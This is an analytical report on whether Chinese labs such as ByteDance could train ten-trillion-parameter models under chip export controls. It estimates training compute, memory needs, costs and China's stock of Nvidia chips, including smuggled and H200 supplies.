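The moderate version has many more supporters. Cunningham holds it, as does Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Luong argues that Chinese labs innovate close to the frontier despite "significant compute constraints", partly because they have to look for alternatives to scaling. IST's *How China Builds AI Power*, an account of a panel held by a US think tank, describes the controls as "reshaping, not halting" Chinese AI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about 80 billion in 2025 alone.

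These people also accept most of the evidence in the previous section. They agree that a compute shortage makes training slower and more expensive, and mainly dispute that it will stop large models from appearing. The moderate version is therefore mostly about whether a developer can complete the run, and much less about how good the finished model will be.

### Unfinished models and better ones

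The obvious objection is that nobody in China has finished training a model of five trillion parameters. The largest completed model, K3, is little more than half the size of the smallest one planned. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who worry about Chinese AI often mistake ambitions for achievements, and that advanced chips and memory are still the binding constraint on China's computing power.

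Supporters can reply that people could have raised the same objection before Moonshot released K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2. This makes a five-trillion-parameter model fairly believable, but a ten-trillion one would be a bigger jump.

A chip shortage may also affect one of these plans without outsiders ever finding out. ByteDance will settle the exact size of its model only later, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). If it runs short of chips, it could stop at six trillion parameters or train on less text. It would still have completed a very large run, and there would be no cancelled project to show outsiders that chips had been short.

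The other objection is that a model built with scarce compute might have been better with more. Efficient designs don't close the gap, because American labs can use them too. Luong points out that mixture-of-experts designs, which DeepSeek helped popularize, are now standard in leading models everywhere. If a new method makes every lab's compute twice as effective, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, accepts that better algorithms could in theory make up for a shortage of compute, but expects them to leak too quickly for either country to gain much of a lead.

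Pre-training has also become a smaller part of the work. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5 to 55 per cent. If that is roughly right, a Chinese lab could match the Americans' pre-training and still have far less compute for everything that follows. Cunningham's analysis suggests that Huawei's chips are less of a handicap in post-training. Much of that work consists of having the model generate and score answers, which resembles serving users, and Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less at that than at pre-training.

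Recent test scores weaken the more optimistic version of the case. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi cost about a quarter as much to use, according to Luong. By November, Moonshot's best model scored 47 and Anthropic's scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so Moonshot's two scores are not comparable, but the 18-point gap in November comes from the same tests. The article also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

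## How much computing a run of this size takes

A ten-trillion-parameter model would be about three and a half times the size of Kimi K3, but training it could take anywhere from two to nearly twenty times as much arithmetic. The amount depends mainly on how many parameters the model will use for each token and how many tokens it will learn from, and ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published either number. We can narrow the range by starting from models whose developers have disclosed more.

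### The six-FLOP rule

Engineers usually write the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. ByteDance's engineers write it as C = τT ≈ 6ND in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides about the company's system for training on more than 10,000 chips. Here τ is the combined speed of the chips and T is the length of the run, so the formula connects a model's design with the hardware and time needed to train it.

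K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so each token of training text takes about 624 billion FLOP. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, because Meituan disclosed a corpus of about that size for LongCat-2.0. Training on that many tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham's own result is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10^25, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the token count. K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). If Moonshot used the same number for K3, the total would be just under 10^25 FLOP.

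The reported number of chips provides a rough check on the K3 estimate. Moonshot trained the model on 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. If those were H100s running at 30 per cent utilization, they would need 42 days for 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That's a believable length for a flagship run, so Moonshot could have trained K3 on 35 trillion tokens. But it could also have used twice as many tokens by running the chips for three months, and the article doesn't give the type of chip or the number of days.

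The rule counts only the arithmetic that involves the model's parameters. It leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. This work is minor for short passages but grows quickly with length. K3 probably does less of it than most models, because Moonshot replaced most of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computing, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The rule also leaves out the work of choosing experts and of recalculating intermediate results that some training software discards to save memory. Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data from other chips, so the waiting shows up only as lower utilization. For these reasons, Cunningham treats his results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

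### Five and ten trillion parameters

If the planned models use the same share of their parameters for each token as K3, 3.7 per cent, a model of 5 trillion parameters would use about 186 billion for each token, and a model of 10 trillion about 371 billion. Training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the smaller model and about 7.8 × 10^25 for the larger. Training on 70 trillion tokens would take twice as much.

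K3's share is only one possible choice. Qwen4-Max uses 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that uses 10 per cent. The table shows how the total changes with the active share. The 2 per cent row is hypothetical, but the share in Chinese models has been falling towards that level.

| Active share | 5 trillion parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 10 trillion parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 10 trillion parameters, 70 trillion tokens |
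|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 3.0% (Qwen4-Max) | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 3.7% (Kimi K3) | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 10% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |

I don't expect a Chinese developer to choose 10 per cent at this size, because the three largest released models whose shares are known all have shares between 3 and 4 per cent.

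Outsiders can easily get the active share wrong, even for a model already in use. Before Moonshot disclosed that K3 has 104 billion active parameters, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the number at about 50 billion. That is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the fraction of experts that K3 uses for each token. But every token also passes through other parts of the model, including the attention layers and two experts that all tokens share. The lower number would have halved the estimate of K3's training compute.

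The number of tokens is just as uncertain. Developers have disclosed training on 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro and more than 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0. A run on 35 trillion would be near the top of this range, and one on 70 trillion would use about twice as many as the largest. ByteDance might well use fewer, given Zhang's complaint about its small data sets. A ten-trillion-parameter model with K3's active share would take only 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens.

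Tokens also differ in length, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words. Every other tokenizer its developers compared would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. A developer who switched to longer tokens could therefore train on the same text with about a sixth less arithmetic.

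A larger model can usually make good use of more text. To get the best model for a given amount of compute, a developer should increase the tokens roughly in step with the active parameters. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that compute then grows with the square of the active parameters. If ByteDance kept K3's ratio of tokens to active parameters (again assuming 35 trillion tokens for K3), a model of 5 trillion parameters would need about 63 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A model of 10 trillion would need 125 trillion tokens and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times as much compute as K3.

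ByteDance doesn't have to keep that ratio. The LessWrong discussion describes K3 as very likely "overtrained", meaning that Moonshot trained it on more text than would be ideal if the only aim were to save training compute. Developers often do this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to serve than a larger one of the same quality. With 35 trillion tokens, a ten-trillion-parameter model would still get about 94 tokens per active parameter, compared with 337 for K3. I think cutting the amount of text is the most likely way for a developer with limited compute to reach ten trillion parameters.

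### What 30,000 chips could do

We can also estimate the computing from the number of chips. Neither Chen and Gao nor Palyekar, in *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, gives that number for ByteDance's run, but 30,000 is a reasonable number to try. It is 1.5 times as many as Moonshot reportedly used for K3, and Chen and Gao write that ByteDance has the largest reserve of computing power in China.

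If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100, and utilization is 30 per cent, the cluster would do 9 × 10^18 useful operations a second. That is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in three months and 1.4 × 10^26 in six. The ten-trillion-parameter model in the main example needs 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 35 trillion tokens, which would take about 100 days. Training on 70 trillion tokens would take about 200 days, slightly more than the three to six months that pre-training usually lasts.

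The type of chip affects this calculation more than almost anything else, and nobody outside ByteDance seems to know which type it is. The table repeats the calculation for 30,000 of Nvidia's H20s and for 30,000 B200s, from its newer Blackwell generation, using each chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Total in 90 days | Total in 180 days | Days for 10 trillion parameters on 35 trillion tokens |
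|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 680 |
| H100 or H800 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | about 100 |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | about 45 |

With 30,000 H20s, even the five-trillion-parameter model would take 11 months. With the same number of B200s, ByteDance could train the ten-trillion-parameter model on 70 trillion tokens in three months. So we can learn very little from the number of chips without knowing their type.

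The assumption of 30 per cent utilization seems fair. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the H800 time it reported implies utilization of about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s. At 15 per cent, the 100-day run would take 200 days. Cunningham also allows for time that a cluster loses to failures and restarts. If the cluster lost a quarter of its time this way, the run would end about a month late.

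Lower precision could shorten the run. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second each time the length of the numbers is halved, and Nvidia pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly with 4-bit numbers. To measure the effect on the model, its researchers took copies from three points in the run and continued training them with 16-bit numbers. The copies' training errors differed from the original run's by less than 0.4 per cent on average. But Nvidia kept some parts of the model, including the last 15 per cent of its layers, at higher precision, so the whole run would be less than four times as fast as one using 16-bit numbers. Older chips such as the H100 also have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

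By these numbers, ByteDance could finish a model of this size without an extraordinary cluster, but it would need far longer than an American developer with the newest hardware. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory complete K3's pre-training in about five days. The ten-trillion-parameter model, with the same active share and amount of text, would take the same chips about 18 days.

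Some developers design a model around the chips they have. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of A.X K2, a Korean model of 688 billion parameters, calculated how many FLOP their 512 B200s would provide in about 70 days, then picked a design to fit. If ByteDance is doing the same, its final parameter count will partly reflect how many chips it could spare. This would be consistent with the report that ByteDance will settle the exact size only later.

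### Same size, different compute

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train than a larger one. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about half as many parameters as Kimi K2, but it uses 55 billion of them for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2, and it was trained on more text. By the six-FLOP rule, Nvidia used about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, more than twice as much as Moonshot used for K2.

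The gap between K3 and xAI's models is much larger. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, each took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that both were versions of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, which is almost the same size as K3. If the estimates are right, each Grok model took more than twenty times as much compute as K3, and more than six times as much as the ten-trillion-parameter model would take on 35 trillion tokens. The comparison is not exact, because Grok 4's total includes a lot of reinforcement learning and the K3 estimate covers only pre-training. Still, ByteDance could train a model three times the size of Grok 4 with much less compute.

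Palyekar cites industry estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 about 5 trillion. Anthropic has not confirmed either number or published the models' active parameter counts or training tokens. A Chinese model with 8 trillion parameters might be as large as Mythos 5, but we could not tell from its size whether its developer had nearly as much compute as Anthropic.

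### Memory for training

A cluster that is fast enough also needs enough memory to train the model, which is much more than the finished parameters take up. In a common set-up, the chips keep a 2-byte copy of each parameter for most of the arithmetic and a more precise 4-byte copy that they update. They also keep a 2-byte gradient, which shows how the parameter should change, and two 4-byte running averages of earlier gradients. That makes 16 bytes per parameter. Muon, the training method that Moonshot adapted for K2, keeps only one running average for most parameters, which lowers the total to about 12 bytes.

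At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 60 to 80 terabytes for a model of 5 trillion parameters and 120 to 160 for one of 10 trillion. A lower active share doesn't reduce this, because the chips must hold all of the parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,500 to 2,000 of them could just hold the larger model's training state, with no room left for the intermediate results of the calculation, which also take up a lot of memory. A cluster of 30,000 has 2,400 terabytes, and the larger model's training state would fill only 5 to 7 per cent of that if the software split it evenly among the chips.

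Total memory is unlikely to stop the run, but moving data around the cluster is harder. In each layer, a token goes to a few experts that may be on different chips, and the results then have to come back. More experts usually means spreading them over more chips. Cunningham notes that one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others because they all need each other's results. Chen and Gao similarly argue that although ByteDance succeeded with a video model of 200 billion parameters, a language model of more than five trillion is a far harder systems problem.

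If these difficulties cut utilization from 30 to 20 per cent, the 100-day run would take 150 days, a serious delay but still within the usual six months.

### Memory for serving and reinforcement learning

After training, the developer can discard the gradients and running averages and store each parameter in fewer bits. Moonshot stores K3's parameters in a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model of 10 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes, and one of 5 trillion about 2.5. The table compares these sizes with the memory of several systems.

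| System | Chips | Total memory | Share that 10 trillion parameters would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 terabytes | about 8 times too large |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 terabytes | over 4 times too large |
| B300 server | 8 | 2.3 terabytes | about twice too large |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 21 terabytes | 24% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, with Ascend 910C chips | 384 | 49 terabytes | 10% |

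K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it doesn't fit in an eight-chip H200 server. Even the five-trillion-parameter model would be slightly too large for the newest eight-chip server in the table. Either model would fit in Nvidia's rack or Huawei's system, with plenty of room for users' conversations.

The rack and the Huawei system are both scale-up domains, in which the links between chips are so fast that the chips can work almost like one machine. Developers can also connect ordinary servers, but those links are slower. Link speed matters most when the model is producing text, because it must finish each token before starting the next.

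K3 has about 90 layers. Most of them send each token to its experts and then collect the results, which makes about 180 exchanges per token if the experts are on different chips. DeepLearning.AI measured K3's output at 62 tokens a second, or 16 milliseconds per token. That leaves less than 0.1 milliseconds for each exchange, including the arithmetic in between. Some systems gain time by guessing several tokens at once and then checking them. Pre-training can tolerate slower exchanges because the chips already have the whole text and can process many thousands of tokens together, working on some while others are moving between chips.

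Mixture-of-experts models have another problem when they produce text. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory before it can use them, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so reading an expert for only one or two tokens is wasteful. Suppose a system with K3's 896 experts is serving 256 requests at once. Each token uses 16 experts in a layer, so if the router spreads the tokens evenly, nearly all of the experts are used, but each processes fewer than five tokens on average. To give each expert 64 tokens, the system would have to serve about 3,600 requests at once, and it would need enough memory for 3,600 conversations as well as for the model.

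A large scale-up domain helps with both problems. If K3's experts were spread over 72 chips, each chip would hold about 12 per layer, compared with 112 on eight chips. Each chip would have fewer parameters to read at every step and more memory free for conversations.

Reinforcement learning has similar needs, because most of the time goes to generating attempts at a task. The chips update the model's parameters only after a program or another model has scored the attempts. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million sandboxes (small, isolated virtual computers), according to codepointer. A single attempt may involve many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors, and these steps must happen in order. If the model generates text slowly, each round of learning takes longer, even if the developer has plenty of chips.

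This also makes reinforcement learning an inefficient use of chips. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 per cent for it in their main text and only 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, both well below their range for pre-training. At 10 per cent utilization, reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much arithmetic as pre-training would take three-fifths as much chip time. The engineering is difficult too. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how their company rebuilt parts of its training software because K3 heavily strained its communication and storage. The company sells this service, so they have some reason to emphasize the difficulty, but K3 is little more than a quarter of the size of a ten-trillion-parameter model.

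A developer with only eight-chip servers could still use such a model. In 2025 DeepSeek described serving V3 from groups of 18 eight-chip H800 servers, with the experts spread over all 144 chips, and a developer could do the same with a larger model. It would probably get fewer tokens from each chip and make users wait longer for answers, and it would get less reinforcement learning done before release. A shortage of large scale-up domains is therefore more likely to affect the quality of a ten-trillion-parameter model, and the price of using it, than to stop a company from pre-training one.

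### From the final run to the whole programme

All of these estimates cover a single successful pre-training run, which Cunningham puts at a fifth or less of the whole programme's compute.

Denain and Wu found similar shares from company accounts. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their spending on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated how many FLOP had gone into the models each company released, and converted this into dollars using the speed, utilization and hourly price of H800s. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Zhipu. The share at OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 per cent.

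These shares measure something slightly different from Cunningham's fifth. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, whereas Cunningham counts it as part of the rest. They also combine all the models a company released over about a year. They measure spending, which is closer to chip time than to FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40 per cent of its estimated training compute went to one video model whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess.

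Training the ten-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens takes about 3 million H100-days. If that is a fifth of the programme's compute, the whole programme takes 15 million H100-days, or about 41,000 H100s for a year. If the share is as low as Zhipu's, the programme takes about 67,000 H100s. A five-trillion-parameter model would need half as many chips in each case.

This may be too high, because experiments don't have to grow in proportion to the final run. ByteDance can reuse much of what it learned from earlier models and read about methods that other developers have tested. If it used only as much compute on experiments and post-training as a K3-sized programme would, four times K3's pre-training compute, the total for the ten-trillion-parameter model would be about 17,500 H100s for a year, and the final run would be nearly half of that. This would be riskier, because ByteDance's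 tests would be small compared with the model it was building. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments in this way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Zhipu's doesn't, and they don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

Failed runs can add to the total. Moonshot reported no sudden jumps in the training error for K2, and Meituan says that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of LongCat-2.0. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra became unstable late in training, and switching to 16-bit numbers didn't fix the problem. If ByteDance had to abandon a 100-day run after 40 days and start again, the model would be at least 40 days late and the company would lose 1.2 million H100-days, about 40 per cent more than K3's entire pre-training would have taken on H100s at the same utilization.

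Money would probably not stop the largest companies. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization and price ($1.50 to $3 per H800-hour), the final run for a model of ten trillion parameters would cost between about $95 million and $440 million. Even five times that, $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion, is well below the $7.6 billion Alibaba spent on capital projects in one quarter. A start-up would find it much harder. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year Denain and Wu studied, and Zhipu $216 million, so the final run alone could have used up either company's research compute budget.

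The final run needs a large group of matching chips with fast links for months at a time. Experiments can run elsewhere on smaller clusters, including ones with different types of chip, so a developer can keep its best cluster free for the final run.

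## Nvidia chips inside China

China probably has Nvidia chips with the combined peak speed of about a million H100s. That is more than thirty times the 30,000 H100s that could pre-train a ten-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days. But roughly half of this computing power comes from smuggled chips, whose whereabouts are mostly unknown, and another fifth comes from H20s, which are slow at training. One company could use only a small part of the total for a single training run.

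### How analysts count the chips

Nobody publishes a count of the Nvidia chips in China, so analysts add up estimates for each kind of supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers four kinds, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Kind of supply | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
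| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate. Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders, and sales of the chips it made specifically for China (the A800, H800 and H20) show roughly how many went there. Chinese purchases of the older A100 are harder to estimate because Nvidia sold it worldwide. Chips from Nvidia's American competitor AMD account for about 22,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents, leaving about 440,000 for Nvidia.

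ChinaTalk used simulations to estimate chip smuggling and cloud rentals to Chinese customers, because smugglers and cloud companies don't disclose these figures. The program picks a random value for each unknown, within limits suggested by news reports and other documents, and calculates a total. It repeats this 200,000 times and takes the median as the estimate, which depends heavily on the limits the analyst chose.

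The range for the total may be too wide. It runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, and the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the ranges for the parts are partly guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

Nick Corvino instead estimated, for ChinaTalk, how much compute China would need for all the AI it trains and uses. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that the two methods gave between 2.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is mildly reassuring because the two writers compared notes only after they had finished. However, the largest item in Corvino's estimate of AI use depends on his guess that Chinese businesses buy about 40 per cent as much AI through APIs as American ones do.

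Chinese officials instead add up the speed of the country's AI computing centres. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts the total at 788 exaFLOP per second at 16-bit precision by June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gave a total of 1,590 exaFLOP per second by the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100s if the precision is the same. That is close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside the country. But the official total doubled in six months, so officials may have changed what they count.

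Analysts also disagree about whether Nvidia is still the main supplier. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken it as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed. Yet Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told The Straits Times that Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Both could be right, because a company can sell many H20s without adding much computing speed. If ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips is right, Nvidia's total in China, including those chips, was about 890,000 H100-equivalents, against about 700,000 for Huawei.

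### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of chip smuggling combines figures for 2024 and 2025. For 2024 it uses an estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from CNAS, a US think tank. For 2025 its own simulation gave 312,000 H100-equivalents. The simulation had given 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell 2.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, so this one case raised the 2025 estimate by 30 per cent.

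Epoch AI has a higher estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for about 300,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but Epoch thinks the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, according to *Geopolitics of AI*.

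Some of the smuggled chips are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter of 2025, and that the Blackwell B200 was the most popular. If an eight-chip B200 server cost $500,000, $1 billion would buy 16,000 B200s, which together are about as fast as 40,000 H100s. That would be enough to train a ten-trillion-parameter model if one company had them all in one place, but there is no sign that one did.

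US officials and news reports have said that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips for training. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a recent study that found signs of training on Blackwell hardware in the numerical patterns of leading Chinese open models. But the patterns can't show where the hardware was, and a developer could have rented it abroad.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful for a large training run than their speed suggests, because Nvidia won't service them and chips fail often in a cluster of thousands. ChinaTalk leaves open how well other engineers can repair them.

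### The H200 opening

The H200 could have made much of this unnecessary. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and about a third faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C. A training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful one of B300s, a top Blackwell chip. Chinese companies with enough H200s could therefore match an American cluster by spending more.

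After President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Beijing had not agreed to the shipments. Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they wanted, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

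Until January 15, 2026, US officials reviewed applications to export advanced computing chips to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Exporters had to certify that China would get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

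In January, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Moon (2026) reports in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them by May. But hardly any chips had arrived by July.

That month The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". This is fairly good evidence that training compute was scarce, because the government made the exception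 while trying to move companies off Nvidia's chips. Presumably it thought Chinese chips weren't yet good enough or plentiful enough for training.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, the first reported deliveries. Their American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those kept outside the mainland, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Companies could use them in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Under the January rule, Washington would still normally refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, but it treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so Hong Kong was one of the few places that might satisfy both governments.

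But it has little spare power or data-centre space. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 30,000 would need about 40 megawatts. A company might find that much, but the 600,000 H200s that had accumulated there by early November would need more than 800 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the size of the stockpile, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By then, several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but Beijing had still not approved large imports. On the mainland's unofficial market, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier.

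On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports. That was only about 2 per cent of the 107.6 billion dollars in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

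2.4 billion dollars would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at 25,000 to 30,000 dollars each. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the sum may include other Hopper products. Even so, Nvidia probably sold more chips than the mainland received, and some of the rest may be among those waiting in Hong Kong.

The 600,000 chips would add more computing power than all the Nvidia chips China had bought legally by the end of 2025, enough for twenty clusters of 30,000. For most of 2026 the immediate obstacle was Beijing's import policy rather than American controls. By changing it, Beijing could have ended this part of the shortage much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Since Nvidia's halt, Beijing's approval may no longer be enough, unless Chinese buyers already own the chips.

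### A forecast for 2026, corrected

In March 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much computing power China would acquire during the year, excluding capacity rented abroad. His middle estimate was the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, with a 90 per cent range from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 per cent to come from legally imported H200s and 25 per cent from Huawei chips made in China. He expected the rest to come from smuggled chips and from chips that other companies made abroad for Huawei in breach of export controls.

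A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H200 at the precisions commonly used for training, so the H200 part of the forecast, 192,000 B300-equivalents, corresponds to about 480,000 H200s. That number was reasonable in March, when Beijing had recently approved more than 400,000.

Far fewer H200s arrived than forecast. If "several" companies means five, the mainland received about 50,000, or 20,000 B300-equivalents. With the rest of the forecast unchanged, the total for the year falls to about 148,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of Grunewald's range. In H100-equivalents, it falls from 800,000 to 370,000.

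The other channels may have made up some of the loss. Smugglers had more reason to sell when prices tripled, and Huawei may have produced more than Grunewald expected. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a graphics card that the export rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. If the card stays below the TPP limit of 4,800, it has at most 30 per cent of an H100's speed, so 3 million could add the equivalent of at most 900,000 H100s.

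That would be an enormous addition on paper, but I doubt it would help much with a very large training run. Nvidia's earlier RTX Pro cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and lack the fast links that connect its data-centre chips, so they are better suited to serving smaller models. The companies had only ordered the cards, and Chinese regulators blocked imports of a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025.

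### Who could gather 30,000 matching chips

Developers prefer to pre-train on thousands of identical chips in one place, because one slow chip can hold up all the others. The table shows how many chips of each type mainland China has received legally, and how many a company would need to match 30,000 H100s.

| Chip | Number in China | H100-equivalents | Number needed to match 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
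| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 95,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 95,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 30,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 200,000 |
| H200 | about 50,000 | about 50,000 | 30,000 |

The first four rows use ChinaTalk's figures, which include chips that have since worn out. The H200 row uses the estimate based on five companies.

China has only about 166,000 H800s and H200s, the two types with the full speed of an H100. They would make five clusters of 30,000 if nobody used them for anything else. Smuggled chips would add to the total, but analysts don't know who has them. The H800s are about three years old, and the Institute for Progress found that developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years.

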